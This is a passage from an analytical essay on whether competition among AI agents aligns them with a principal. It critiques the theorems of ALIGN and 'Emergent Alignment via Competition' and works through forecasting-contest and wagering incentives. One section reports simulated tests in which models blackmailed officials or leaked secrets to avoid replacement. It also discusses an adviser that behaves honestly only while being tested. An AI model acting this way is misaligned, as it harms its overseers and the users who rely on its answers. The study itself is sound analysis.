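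The result comes from Hajiaghayi and colleagues. Suppose the single agent would submit candidate *a*, its favourite among those the principal accepts. When several agents share the candidates, one of them holds *a*. That agent cannot prefer another acceptable candidate to *a*, because *a* was the favourite in the whole pool. By the first assumption, it would submit a different acceptable candidate only if that candidate was at least as good for the principal. The principal therefore receives a submission at least as good as *a*, and may receive something better from another agent.

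An example with four candidates shows where the improvement comes from.

| Candidate | Value to the principal | Value to the agent that holds it |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| *b* | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| *c* | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| *d* | 0.6 | 0.2 |

A single agent with all four candidates would submit *a*, and the principal would get 0.5. If instead one agent has *a* and *c* and another has *b* and *d*, the first submits *a* and the second submits *b*, because each agent's other candidate is worse for both the agent and the principal. The principal chooses *b* and gets 0.8.

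The principal did better because it saw two proposals instead of one, and the proof of part (a) relies on nothing else. Neither agent changed its submission in response to the risk of losing, so the theorem is good evidence that having more proposals to choose from helps the principal, but not that rivalry does.

The theorem proves only that some rule exists under which the principal does no worse, although Zhu and colleagues describe the result as a strict improvement. The rule may include a threshold. For a principal that accepts anything, as in ALIGN, the same reasoning gives a comparison with a single agent whose favourite answer is always accepted. If that favourite is the most frequent answer, the comparison is with a majority vote.

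The theorem measures improvement by the principal's own assessment. If the principal in the running case prefers 15 to 12, then moving from 12 to 15 counts as an improvement, even though 12 is correct.

### What part (b) promises

Part (b) says that the principal can get the full benchmark if the agents are willing to give something up. Each agent submits whichever of its candidates the principal likes best, so the principal receives the best candidate that anyone holds. This is true by definition. What the theorem adds is a limit on how much an agent might be giving up by cooperating. With *N* agents, the limit is

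2(1 − exp(−*N*²/(2(*N* − 1)²))).

The table compares this limit with ALIGN's rewards, which lie between −1 and 1 and so cover a range of 2.

| Number of agents | Limit on what an agent gives up | Share of the full range |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.73 | 86% |
| 3 | 1.35 | 68% |
| 5 | 1.08 | 54% |
| 10 | 0.92 | 46% |
| Very many | 0.79 | 39% |

A strategy is part of an approximate equilibrium if no agent could gain more than some stated amount by abandoning it. When this amount is small, agents have little incentive to abandon the strategy. But with three agents, part (b) does not rule out each agent gaining as much as 1.35 by no longer cooperating.

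No agent in ALIGN could gain that much, whatever its preferences. Suppose that an agent's rivals all cooperate, and let *q* be the chance that the agent's best candidate, as judged by the principal, would beat a given rival's submission. With evenly spaced ranks, the agent's expected rank is 2*q* − 1 if it submits that candidate, and no higher if it submits another. The reward is the rank multiplied by a confidence between 0 and 1. If 2*q* − 1 is positive, the expected reward from cooperating is at least 0, and no other submission can earn more than 2*q* − 1. If 2*q* − 1 is negative, cooperating earns at least 2*q* − 1, and no other submission can earn more than 0. The agent can therefore gain at most the absolute value of 2*q* − 1 by switching. Because the agents are alike, *q* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so this gain averages at most 0.5 over many problems.

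Every limit in the table is above 0.5, so the approximate equilibrium in part (b) exists even if the agents' interests are completely opposed to the principal's. Its existence is therefore no evidence that competition has aligned those interests. The original result by Hajiaghayi and colleagues has a similar weakness. In their model, only the winner receives a reward, which is at most 1. One of *N* similar agents cannot expect more than 1/*N* if its rivals cooperate, yet the limit on what it gives up is 0.86 for two agents and never falls below 0.39.

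The proof also bounds a more informative number, the probability that every agent's self-interested choice is also the principal's favourite among that agent's candidates. Hajiaghayi and colleagues show that with *N* agents this probability is at least exp(−*N*²/(2(*N* − 1)²)), which is 14% for two agents, 32% for three and close to 61% for very many. The bound rises because each agent becomes more concerned with winning as the number of agents grows. But they assume that a candidate's value to the agent is independent of its value to the principal, and that both are uniformly distributed. They leave positively correlated values as an open problem.

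### Does positive correlation help?

Zhu and colleagues claim to solve this problem. Agents and principals working on the same question will tend to agree about which answers are good, so independence is unrealistic. They state in Lemma 3 that positive correlation makes an agent at least as likely to choose the principal's favourite as under independence.

The proof relies on stochastic dominance, a much stronger condition than positive correlation. If the principal scores one candidate above another, the agent must be at least as likely to value the first above any given level as the second. Positive correlation is only an overall trend, so it allows exceptions, including among the principal's favourite candidates, where they matter most.

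Suppose an agent prefers conventional solutions, which the principal considers good but not outstanding. The principal's scores are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The agent assigns a value of 1 to every candidate that scores between 0.5 and 0.9, and 0 to all others. The correlation between the agent's values and the principal's scores is 0.57, which is higher than any of the average correlations that Zhu and colleagues measured.

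When this agent has sixteen candidates, there is about an 81% chance that at least one scores above 0.9 and at least one other falls in the range the agent likes. The agent then submits a candidate from that range, so it chooses the principal's favourite only 19% of the time. If it instead valued a random 40% of candidates at 1, regardless of score, it would choose the principal's favourite 40% of the time. Positive correlation makes agreement less likely here, which contradicts the lemma.

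Assuming stochastic dominance would not fully repair the proof. The proof also treats the agent as valuing every candidate except the principal's favourite no more highly than a typical candidate. This is wrong for an agent with several excellent candidates, because it may value all of them highly. Hajiaghayi and colleagues' question therefore remains open. The limits in part (b) still hold by the simpler argument above, but the claim that positive correlation makes agents more cooperative has no valid proof.

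### Where repeated play leads

ALIGN's other two theorems concern how agents learn over many rounds. Theorem 2 limits an agent's regret against the best fixed strategy. After *T* rounds, the total regret is at most

(1/4 + *D*)√*T*,

where *D* measures how far that fixed strategy is from the agent's initial table of probabilities. For an agent that begins with sixteen equally likely candidates, *D* is at most ln 16, or about 2.8. The total can grow, but the average per round shrinks towards zero. This is a standard property of exponential weights, and it holds for the version of ALIGN that gives each alternative its own rank. The limit on average regret is about 0.68 after 20 rounds and 0.10 after 1,000.

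The stronger claim in Theorem 3 is that the agents' average policies approach a Nash equilibrium. An agent's average policy is the probability with which it submitted each candidate, averaged over all rounds. The proof assumes that the agents' average total reward equals the total they would earn if each independently followed its average policy.

That is not true in general. Suppose two agents both submit algebraic solutions in odd rounds and geometric ones in even rounds. Each agent's average policy is half algebra and half geometry. If they followed these average policies independently, half of the rounds would pair an algebraic solution with a geometric one, which never happened in the actual contest. The rewards in those rounds could be quite different.

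The step is valid for two-player zero-sum games, where the rewards add up to zero whether or not the players coordinate. Zhu and colleagues present their theorem as extending a result for such games to any number of agents. But although ALIGN's ranks add up to zero, its rewards generally do not, because it multiplies each rank by a different confidence. In the running case, the rewards of 0.9, 0 and −0.4 add up to 0.5. The theorem would hold if the ranks were evenly spaced and every candidate had the same confidence, but then there would be no reason to multiply by confidence.

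In games with several players and general payoffs, low regret is known to lead to a coarse correlated equilibrium, a weaker kind of stability than a Nash equilibrium. This is a probability distribution over combinations of submissions, one from each agent, such that no agent could raise its average reward by always submitting the same candidate while the others continued as before. Every Nash equilibrium meets this condition, but so do some patterns in which the agents' choices depend on one another, as when both alternate between algebra and geometry. Theorem 2 implies that the overall record of play in ALIGN approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria, but not that the agents' separate average policies approach a Nash equilibrium.

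Even if Theorem 3 were correct, we could learn very little from it about contests as short as those in the experiments. Its margin of error includes a term for the randomness of the submissions. With three agents, sixteen candidates each and 95% confidence, this term is about 5 after 20 rounds, although the rewards cover a range of only 2. Reducing the term to 0.1 would take roughly 49,000 rounds.

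The equilibrium in Theorem 3 also may not give the principal what Theorem 1 guarantees. Theorem 1 relies on Pareto-optimal play, which the actual rewards in ALIGN's contest do not always encourage.

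## The case that competition can offset misaligned aims

ALIGN's theory requires agents whose preferences do not conflict with the principal's. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* allows every agent to have the wrong aims, and examines whether the principal can still benefit if those aims are wrong in different ways. Here the principal is a user who consults several AI models before making a decision, and the agents are the models or the companies that build them.

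### Two advisers with opposite biases

Suppose a doctor has to choose between drug X and drug Y. X suits 60 patients in 100 and Y suits the other 40, but she cannot tell which drug suits a given patient. Her utility is 0.7 if she prescribes the right drug and 0.3 if she prescribes the wrong one. Two AI advisers can tell which drug is right, but the maker of X owns one and the maker of Y owns the other. Each adviser's utility is the doctor's utility, plus 0.3 if she prescribes its owner's drug or minus 0.3 if she prescribes the rival's.

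| Prescription | Doctor | Adviser X | Adviser Y | Average of the two advisers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, right | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| X, wrong | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Y, right | 0.7 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Y, wrong | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Both advisers are badly misaligned, since each prefers its owner's drug even for patients it does not suit. But their biases cancel, so the average of their values equals the doctor's values.

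The paper calls this property market alignment. Write *u*(*a*, *y*) for the user's utility when she takes action *a* and the facts are *y*, and *U*ᵢ(*a*, *y*) for agent *i*'s. A group of *N* agents satisfies the condition with error ε if there are non-negative weights *w*ᵢ that add up to 1, and a constant *c*, such that for every action and every state of the facts

|*w*₁*U*₁(*a*, *y*) + … + *w*ₙ*U*ₙ(*a*, *y*) + *c* − *u*(*a*, *y*)| ≤ ε,

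where the last term in the sum belongs to agent *N*. The constant is harmless because adding the same amount to every outcome changes nobody's preferences. The doctor's case satisfies the condition with weights of one half, *c* = 0 and ε = 0. The weights only have to exist, so neither the doctor nor the advisers need to know them.

If the maker of X owned both advisers, every mixture of their values would overvalue X by 0.3 and undervalue Y by 0.3, and the smallest possible ε would be 0.3.

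### Why opposite biases help the user

The game begins when each agent commits to a policy, which determines what it will say given what it knows and the conversation so far. A company does this when it releases a model with fixed weights. The user then observes the policies and decides how to question the agents and how to act on their answers. A particular case arises only after this. The user talks to each agent separately for a set number of rounds, then takes an action. Everyone's payoff depends only on that action and the facts of the case.

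If both advisers say nothing, the doctor prescribes X to everyone and averages 0.54. Adviser Y gets 0.24, and would get 0.64 by telling the truth. Adviser Y could do even better by recommending Y for the 40 patients it suits and for 39 of those who need X. The doctor knows this policy but follows the recommendation anyway, because Y is right for 40 of those 79 patients. Adviser Y now gets 0.72, and the doctor still averages only about 0.54. But adviser X now gets 0.37, and can raise that to 0.76 by telling the doctor the truth about every patient.

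The same reasoning applies to any Nash equilibrium. Either adviser can bring about the truthful outcome on its own, which is worth 0.76 to adviser X and 0.64 to adviser Y. In equilibrium neither can gain by switching, so each must already get at least that amount, and their average payoff is at least 0.70. The doctor's payoff equals this average, so she gets at least the 0.70 she would get with a perfectly aligned adviser.

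Theorem 1 generalizes this argument. In every Nash equilibrium, the user gets at least what one perfectly aligned agent could give her, minus 2ε. The theorem assumes that the user would act the same way whichever single agent switched to the ideal policy. This holds if a single aligned agent could lead her to the best action that her information and the agents' information allow, for example by telling her everything it knows.

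When the maker of X owns both advisers, the theorem guarantees the doctor only 0.70 − 0.60 = 0.10, which is less than the doctor would get by always prescribing the wrong drug. It is now an equilibrium for both advisers to stay silent, which gives them 0.84 each, the most they could get, and leaves the doctor with 0.54. *A model of expertise* (2001) reached a similar conclusion about a decision-maker who consults two experts in turn. Consulting both never helps if their biases point in the same direction, and always helps if they point in opposite directions.

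To benefit from hearing both sides, the principal needs the agents to respond to each other. The paper shows this with a judge who values a right verdict at 2 and a wrong one at 1, and a defendant who is guilty with probability 2/3. The prosecutor always prefers a conviction and the defence an acquittal, and their payoffs add up to the judge's. If each lawyer plans as if the judge heard nobody else, the prosecutor reveals nothing, since a judge with no evidence would convict. The defence presents all the innocent defendants and half of the guilty ones as innocent. The judge then averages 5/3, the same as if she had convicted everyone without listening, instead of the 2 she would get if every verdict were right.

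### Users who reason less well, and users who test first

Theorem 1 assumes that the user questions the agents optimally and draws the right conclusions from their answers. Theorems 2 and 5 assume a simpler routine. In each round, she honestly reports the value she expects from each action. At the end, she picks an action at random, with probability proportional to exp(λ*v*), where *v* is the action's expected value and λ controls how strongly she favors the best one. With *m* actions to choose from, this randomness lowers her expected value by at most ln(*m*)/λ. It also means that a small difference in what she learns changes her choice probabilities only slightly, so it matters less which agent she learns from.

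Theorem 5 adds the condition that the user's information and the agents' are substitutes, which roughly means that each is less useful to someone who already has the other. The user then does nearly as well as if she knew everything the agents know. However, even with two actions and perfect market alignment, the guarantee requires more than 10²² rounds of conversation to limit the loss to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Real conversations might converge much faster than this worst case, but the theorem doesn't show that they do.

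Theorem 6 covers a more practical setup, in which the user tests each agent separately, works out how well she would do with it on average, and then uses only the best one. In every equilibrium she again gets at least the aligned benchmark minus 2ε, now without any condition on anyone's information. If she were doing worse than that, any agent could win her custom by offering the ideal policy, and she would then act the same way whichever agent offered it.

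### Do mixtures of models match what users want?

The paper tests the market alignment condition by fitting mixtures of models to a target. In one experiment, GPT-4.1 mini played the user by scoring 1,000 moral scenarios as "an everyday person with common sense". GPT-4.1 then reworded this instruction in 100 ways to create 100 imperfect agents. The best mixture of their scores with non-negative weights had a mean squared error 52% lower than the best single agent's. In a second experiment, the agents rated films and the target was the average human rating. The reduction was 75%, or 71% when the weights had to add up to 1. Both experiments measured the error on data that was not used to fit the weights.

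A third experiment compared the opinions of nine language models with those of individual Americans in a survey. Across four sets of topics, with 50 respondents sampled for each, the best mixture was again closer to the respondents than the best single model.

These results support the idea that a mixture can be better aligned than any of its parts, but they don't show that ε is small. The condition limits the worst error over all actions and states, whereas the experiments measured average squared error. Even a 75% reduction in squared error only halves the typical error.

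The researchers also calculated equilibria for the version in which the user tests first, using tables of utilities for up to six agents. The user's worst equilibrium sometimes matched the theoretical minimum but was usually better, and adding a second agent often helped her considerably. No language model played these games, so the results show how much the theorem underestimates the user's outcomes in them, but not how real models would behave.

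### Many users with different preferences

A company usually has many users who want different things. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, study companies that compete for such users. Each user tests the models and picks one. Their condition requires each company's payoff to be close to a sum of separate components, one for each user's action, and each user's utility to be close to a non-negative mixture of the components that concern her.

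If the companies can offer each user a different policy, every user does nearly as well in every equilibrium as she would with an aligned company. The aligned company in this comparison has only the information that all the companies share, so the guarantee doesn't stop a dominant company from withholding something only it knows. The guarantee still holds if companies that don't satisfy the condition join, or if new users join, whatever their preferences.

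The guarantee can fail completely when a company has to offer everyone the same policy. Suppose two users each try to guess a number from 1 to 100. Each user gets 1 for a correct guess, 0 for a wrong guess, and 0.05 for declining to guess. Two companies know the number. The first company gets 1/3 if user 1 guesses correctly and 2/3 if user 2 declines, and the second gets the same payoffs with the users swapped.

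If both companies stay silent, both users decline, because a blind guess is worth only 0.01 on average. Each company then gets 2/3. A company that revealed the number would have to reveal it to both users and would get only 1/3, so silence is an equilibrium. The users get 0.05 each instead of 1. With personalized policies, the first company would tell user 1 and the second would tell user 2. Both companies would then get 1/3, less than from silence, but neither could prevent this alone.

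Collina and colleagues recover a guarantee for shared policies under a stronger condition: each company's payoff must be close to a non-negative mixture of the users' utilities. If one policy is best for every user, such as revealing everything, a user loses at most 2ε/λ, where λ is now the largest weight that any of these companies gives her. In survey data with demographic groups as the users, 1/λ for the worst-served group was about 7 with the best single model and over 10,000 with the worst. When 1/λ is 7, an error ε of just over 0.07 makes the guarantee empty. Adding one or two models reduced 1/λ by orders of magnitude.

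### How this differs from a reward for rank

An agent in ALIGN gains from a high rank, whatever the principal does next. In the market game, an agent's payoff depends only on the user's action, so an agent she never picks still gains if she takes the action it prefers. The agents also do not report their confidence. The user calculates probabilities herself from what the agents tell her and what she knows about their policies, as the doctor did when she found that a recommendation of Y was right 40 times in 79.

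This has a disadvantage when agents share a bias, because they then have no reason to compete, but a reward for being chosen could give them one. Suppose the maker of X owns both advisers, but each adviser also values a small fee that the doctor pays to the one she picks after testing. The adviser she did not pick can win the fee by revealing slightly more than its rival, with almost no effect on its other aims. The rival can respond in the same way, and this continues until the doctor gets the full truth. This works only if she picks the adviser whose advice leads to the best results for her patients, because a fee for the most convincing adviser would reward persuasion.

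### Hidden information and hidden aims

The doctor can allow for an adviser's bias because she knows the adviser's policy. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that a principal will usually know this much. In the systems it considers, a supervising model divides a task among other models and combines their results. Each agent sees material that the supervisor doesn't, nobody can reliably read an agent's aims from its weights, and its written reasoning may be missing or misleading. If the supervisor checked everything, it would lose the benefit of delegating.

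They also argue that agents may develop aims of their own. They cite simulated tests in which models from several developers sometimes blackmailed officials or leaked secrets when this was the only way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals. They conclude that scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues misaligned aims, is a rational response to imperfect monitoring and takes two forms known in economics. In moral hazard, the agent takes harmful actions that the principal cannot see. In adverse selection, the agent hides what kind of agent it is until the principal has chosen it.

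Adverse selection is a serious problem for Theorem 6. An adviser that recognizes tests could tell the truth during them, win the contract, and then recommend X for everyone. Fixed weights do not prevent this, because a fixed policy can behave differently when it is being tested. The theorem assumes that the user knows the whole policy, but a real tester sees only a sample of its behavior. Hidden aims also make it hard to check whether a group of agents satisfies market alignment, which *Emergent Alignment via Competition* leaves as an open question.

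Rauba and colleagues present an argument without new experiments, and their account of models scheming against other models is largely a forecast. They argue that models can be treated as rational agents because developers train them to optimize objectives, but this doesn't tell us what a trained model will pursue in an unfamiliar game. They consider competition a possible remedy, listing tournaments alongside audits as worth studying. In their main example of a remedy, a mine owner who cannot see how hard a miner works pays a $100 bonus when the miner finds gold, which raises the owner's expected profit from $1,000 to about $1,433. The bonus works because the owner can see whether there is gold, whereas a principal that cannot check answers has no equivalent outcome to reward.

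### When agents share a bias or a training origin

Even the doctor's two rival advisers can share a bias if some patients need no drug. Suppose each adviser values this option 0.3 less than the doctor does, just as it does with the rival's drug. The biases for and against each drug still cancel, but the average adviser now undervalues giving no drug by 0.3. The best choice of the constant *c* leaves an error of 0.15 on each option, so ε is 0.15 and the guarantee falls from 0.70 to 0.40.

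Adding more drug makers would dilute this bias, because each favors only its own product, but it would not dilute a bias that every agent shares. If every agent overvalues X relative to Y by at least *b*, so does every mixture of them, and ε is at least *b*/2 however many agents there are.

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* suggests that market alignment could arise if developers all aim their models at the user's utility and miss it independently. With two actions and two possible states, 254 such models would be enough to make ε at most 0.1 with 95% probability. But models that learn from the same data may miss in the same direction, and averaging cannot remove the error they share. In the film experiment, the simple average of all 100 agents was worse than the best single agent, which suggests shared error, since independent errors would mostly have cancelled. Some shared bias is unsurprising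 because the agents were made by rewording a single instruction.

Agents can also share mistakes about the facts, which affects the guarantee differently. The theorems compare the user's result with what an aligned agent could achieve using the same information. If all the available evidence misleads the agents into thinking that the answer to the maths problem is 15, an aligned agent would recommend 15 too, so the guarantee still holds even though the user gets the wrong answer.

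Different companies' models make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined how often pairs of models gave the same answer when both were wrong. A model from Google and one from the company Writer were both wrong on about 22% of the test questions, and they gave the same answer on 99.9% of those. The researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models. Agreement was higher between models with shared characteristics and between more accurate models. A principal that recruits the most accurate agents may therefore get the ones most likely to make the same mistakes.

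If two models are rarely wrong together, it matters less how often they give the same answer when both are wrong. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) accounts for this by measuring, among all pairs of attempts in which at least one model is wrong, the share in which both give the same wrong answer.

Self-consistency may not expose these shared mistakes. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with Claude models on 46 difficult science questions, and all four models got six of them wrong. In one comparison, GPT-4.1 and a Claude model had average self-consistency of about 0.85 and 0.78 on the wrong answers they shared, but there were only 12 such answers and the result was not statistically significant. If the pattern holds more widely, ALIGN would give these mistakes a large weight.

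## The objection that prizes for rank reward exaggeration

When a principal rewards each agent according to its Brier score, an agent does best by reporting its belief. Many contests instead give a prize to whoever scores best, and an honest agent can then lose to one that exaggerates, even though the score is proper. Researchers studied this problem in human forecasting contests long before anyone held contests between language models.

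### Overtaking a rival

Suppose two agents both submit the answer 12, and each reports a probability that it is correct. An audit later determines whether the answer is correct, and the agent with the better Brier score wins the prize. One agent believes the probability is 0.65 and knows that its rival will report 0.70.

If the agent reports 0.65, it beats its rival only when 12 is wrong, so it wins with probability 0.35. If it reports 0.71, it beats its rival whenever 12 is correct, so it wins with probability 0.65. The exaggeration lowers its expected score by only 0.0036 but nearly doubles its chance of the prize. Replacing the Brier score with another strictly proper score wouldn't help, because the report closer to the outcome always scores better on a single yes-or-no question.

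The rival can then report 0.72, and the two can keep raising their reports to exceed each other's. If a coin toss settles ties, the only equilibrium in which neither agent randomizes is for both to report 1. The principal then learns that both agents think 12 is more likely right than wrong, but not how likely they think it is. Adding smaller prizes for lower ranks has the same effect. An agent with a belief of 0.65 has a 0.65 chance of beating any given rival if it reports more than that rival and a 0.35 chance if it reports less, so it does best by reporting more than all of them.

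Real forecasters may care about both their score and their rank. Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, model such forecasters and find that they should typically exaggerate towards 0 or 1. In the example, even a small bonus for winning, worth just over 1.2% of the maximum score, makes 0.71 a better report than 0.65. They also show how a decision-maker can revise competitive reports to allow for the exaggeration. But the decision-maker needs some idea of how much each forecaster wants to win, and can't recover beliefs from reports that are all equal to 1.

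A prize for rank can also discourage exaggeration when agents submit different answers. Suppose agent A submits 12, agent B submits 15 and reports 0.7, and A thinks that 12 is right with probability 0.6, 15 with probability 0.3 and neither with probability 0.1. Any report by A between 0.3 and 0.7 wins if 12 is right or if both answers are wrong, which gives A a 0.7 chance of the prize. A report above 0.7 wins only if 12 is right. A therefore has no reason to exaggerate, but a report of 0.31 gives it the same chance as an honest 0.6. More generally, a prize for rank makes an agent's best report depend on what its rivals report, and exaggeration is the most common form of this problem.

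*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests. The winner of its 2017 contest to predict college basketball results said that he had modelled his competitors' likely submissions as well as the games, then searched for the submission with the best chance of finishing in the top five. The paper points out that this hurts the organizer because the forecasts are no longer honest and the forecasters spend effort on predicting one another.

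### Contests over many problems

*Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) shows that the best forecaster can have a reason to hedge by reporting more moderate probabilities than it believes, however many events the contest covers. Adding more problems to a contest therefore does not always restore honesty, even though it reduces the role of luck.

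For example, suppose an agent correctly believes that each of three independent answers has a 0.9 chance of being right, while its rival reports 0.5 for all three. If the agent reports 0.9, it gains 0.24 on its rival for each right answer and loses 0.56 for each wrong one. One wrong answer makes it lose the contest, so its chance of winning is 0.9³, or about 73%. If it reports 0.7, it gains 0.16 for each right answer and loses 0.24 for each wrong one. It can then win even with one wrong answer, which raises its chance of winning to about 97%. Because the agent is ahead on average, it is more likely to win by protecting its lead than by maximizing its expected score.

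With twenty such problems, the honest agent would win about 98.9% of the time and the hedging agent about 99.96%. The incentive to hedge remains, but the gain is only about one percentage point. Monroe and colleagues also find that two contestants will be roughly honest if they are uncertain enough about the events and about which of them is the better forecaster. Three agents that face each other repeatedly and learn their ranks each time might not stay that uncertain.

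### Drawing the winner by lottery

Witkowski and colleagues prove that if the reports and outcomes fully determine the winner, honesty cannot always be strictly better than every other report. On a single question, with the rivals' reports fixed, a report either always wins, never wins, wins only if the answer is right, or wins only if it is wrong. There are infinitely many possible reports, so at least two must win in exactly the same cases. An agent whose belief equals one of them would do just as well by reporting the other.

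Their remedy is to draw the winner at random, with better odds for better scores. If *n* agents have scores *s*ᵢ between 0 and 1, agent *i* wins with probability

1/*n* + (1/*n*)(*s*ᵢ − the average score of the other agents).

Each agent starts with an equal chance of winning, which rises if it scores better than the others and falls if it scores worse. The chances are never negative and always add up to 1. An agent's report affects only its own score, so the agent maximizes its chance of winning by maximizing its expected score, which it does by reporting honestly. The method of subtracting the others' scores from an agent's own comes from *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules* (Kilgour and Gerchak, 2004), which used it to set payments.

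Dividing each agent's score by the total of all the scores would also give chances of winning that add up to 1, but agents would not always do best by reporting honestly. Suppose an agent believes that an answer has an even chance of being right, and its rival reports 1. By Witkowski and colleagues' calculation, the agent would win with probability 0.71 if it reported 0.5 and 0.74 if it reported 0.8. The total depends on the outcome, so dividing by it makes the agent's score count for more in some outcomes than in others.

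The next table returns to the agent with a belief of 0.65 and a rival that reports 0.70.

| Agent's report | Expected Brier score | Chance of winning if the best score wins | Chance of winning in the lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.7725 | 0.35 | 0.501 |
| 0.71 | 0.7689 | 0.65 | 0.499 |
| 1.00 | 0.6500 | 0.65 | 0.440 |

An agent in the lottery does best by reporting honestly, whatever its rivals report and even if it thinks they know more than it does. Its attitude to risk doesn't matter either, because there is only one prize and a higher chance of winning it is always better. More accurate agents are also more likely to win.

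The drawback is that the best forecaster often loses. The honest agent in the table wins only slightly more than half the time, and no agent's chance of winning can exceed 2/*n*. With ten agents, an agent that was certain and right would win only 20% of the time, even if the other nine were all certain and wrong. For two forecasters and one event, Witkowski and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, no other truthful contest selects the more accurate forecaster more often.

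Their second scheme reduces this drawback by holding a separate lottery for each event and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. If one of two agents has an average Brier score 0.1 higher than the other's, it wins about 55% of the lotteries. It would take the prize about 84% of the time after 101 events and over 99.9% of the time after 1,001. Agents still do best by reporting honestly if they believe that the events are independent, so that learning about one would not change their beliefs about the others. A set of maths problems that all test the same trick would not meet this condition.

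### Separating the stake from the report

A wagering mechanism also compares agents' scores, but it pays according to the size of the difference instead of awarding a single prize. In the version that Lambert, Langford and colleagues (2008), in *Self-Financed Wagering Mechanisms for Forecasting*, propose, each agent puts up a stake *m*ᵢ and reports a probability. Once the outcome is known, its net payment is

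*m*ᵢ(*s*ᵢ − *S*),

where *s*ᵢ is its score, between 0 and 1, and *S* is the average of all the scores, weighted by stake. Suppose three agents stake 2, 1 and 1, and score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5. The weighted average is (1.8 + 0.6 + 0.5)/4 = 0.725.

| Stake | Score | Difference from the average | Net payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.175 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.6 | −0.125 | −0.125 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.225 | −0.225 |

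The payments add up to zero, so the less accurate agents pay the more accurate one and the principal pays nothing. No agent can lose more than its stake. Raising an agent's score also raises the average, but only in proportion to its share of the stakes. The first agent put up half of the total, so raising its score by 0.1 raises the average by 0.05 and its net payment by 2 × 0.05 = 0.1. Its payment always rises with its score, so it does best by reporting honestly, whatever the stakes.

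Multiplying rank by confidence uses one number as both the stake and the report, whereas a wagering mechanism keeps them separate, though both schemes multiply a comparison with rivals by a number that belongs to the agent. If agents could state their own confidence under rank times confidence, they would treat it as a stake and choose an extreme, as with the linear reward discussed earlier. In a wagering mechanism, agent C can report that its answer of 9 has only a 0.3 chance of being right and still stake a large amount on that forecast. It will profit if the forecast is more accurate than its rivals' forecasts. Under rank times confidence, it could express the same doubt only by lowering its stake.

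A designer could apply this separation to ALIGN by keeping self-consistency as the stake, asking each agent for a probability as well, and using audits to score the probabilities. Once an agent had settled on an answer, it would do best to report an honest probability. However, this would reward accurate forecasts rather than correct answers, since an agent could do well by submitting a wrong answer and giving it a low probability.

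Lambert and colleagues' mechanism also prevents agents from gaining by entering under several names, which matters for language models because they are easy to copy. If the first agent in the table split into two copies with stakes of 1 each, each copy would receive 0.175, for the same total of 0.35. The older rule, which pays each agent its score minus the average of the others' scores, rewards copying. With the same three scores and no stakes, the best agent would receive 0.9 − 0.55 = 0.35 by entering once, but about 0.47 in total by entering twice.

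The guarantee of honesty assumes that agents care only about their expected payment, choose their stakes before their reports, and don't revise their beliefs in response to what others do. Lambert, Langford and colleagues (2014) relax the last assumption in *An Axiomatic Characterization of Wagering Mechanisms*. A bias can then arise if the total amount staked carries information about the outcome. In one of their examples, a well-informed player stakes money only after seeing proof that the event will not happen. Another player, who thinks the event has an even chance, knows that her forecast matters more when the total stake is large, and that a large total is evidence against the event. She therefore reports about 49% instead of 50%. Such biases shrink towards zero as the number of participants grows.

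Another weakness is that when agents disagree, a participant can sometimes make a guaranteed profit, as Chen, Devanur and colleagues observe in *Removing Arbitrage from Wagering Mechanisms*. Suppose two agents stake 1 each and report 0.2 and 0.8. The outcome determines which of them gets a Brier score of 0.96 and which gets 0.36. A third agent that stakes 1 and reports 0.5 will score 0.75 either way. The average of the three scores is 0.69, so the third agent gains 0.06 for certain without knowing anything about the question. A principal that used winnings to identify its best-informed agents could therefore make mistakes.

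### A bet against a random threshold

A principal can also elicit an honest probability from each agent without comparing agents. The agent reports a confidence *c* that its answer is correct. The principal then draws a threshold *t* uniformly at random between 0 and 1. If *t* is at or below *c*, the agent gets a prize if its answer is correct. If *t* is above *c*, the agent gets a lottery ticket that wins the same prize with probability *t*.

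The principal uses the agent's reported confidence to decide when to swap its answer for a lottery ticket. An agent that believes its answer has a 65% chance of winning wants to keep the answer when the ticket's chance is lower and take the ticket when it is higher. It gets this by reporting 0.65. If it reported 0.9 and the ticket had an 80% chance of winning, it would miss the ticket and keep an answer that it expects to win only 65% of the time.

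For an agent with belief *q*, the total chance of the prize is

*qc* + (1 − *c*²)/2.

The first term is the chance that the agent keeps its answer and the answer is right. The second is the chance that it gets a ticket and the ticket wins. As *c* increases, the total changes at a rate of *q* − *c*, so it is highest when *c* = *q*. The agent with a belief of 0.65 has a 0.711 chance of the prize if it reports honestly and a 0.680 chance if it reports 0.9. Reporting *c* instead of *q* lowers the chance by (*c* − *q*)²/2, which is half the amount by which it would worsen the expected Brier score.

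As in Witkowski and colleagues' lottery, the agent's attitude to risk makes no difference. Unlike in the lottery, an agent's chance of winning the bet doesn't fall when its rivals score better, but several agents can win, so the principal may have to award several prizes. Even with the bet, an agent still has a reason to overstate its confidence if it also gains whenever its reported confidence exceeds a cutoff for selection.

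An honest report can still be wrong if the agent's belief is wrong. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) asked five language models to answer reasoning questions and state their confidence. The models were not competing, yet on average they overestimated the probability that they were right, by between 20% for OpenAI's o1 and 60% for the older GPT-3.5. People who answered a sample of the same questions overestimated it by only 4%. Removing a prize for rank would take away a reason to exaggerate, but it would not correct this overconfidence.

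### Two predictors who advise a decision-maker

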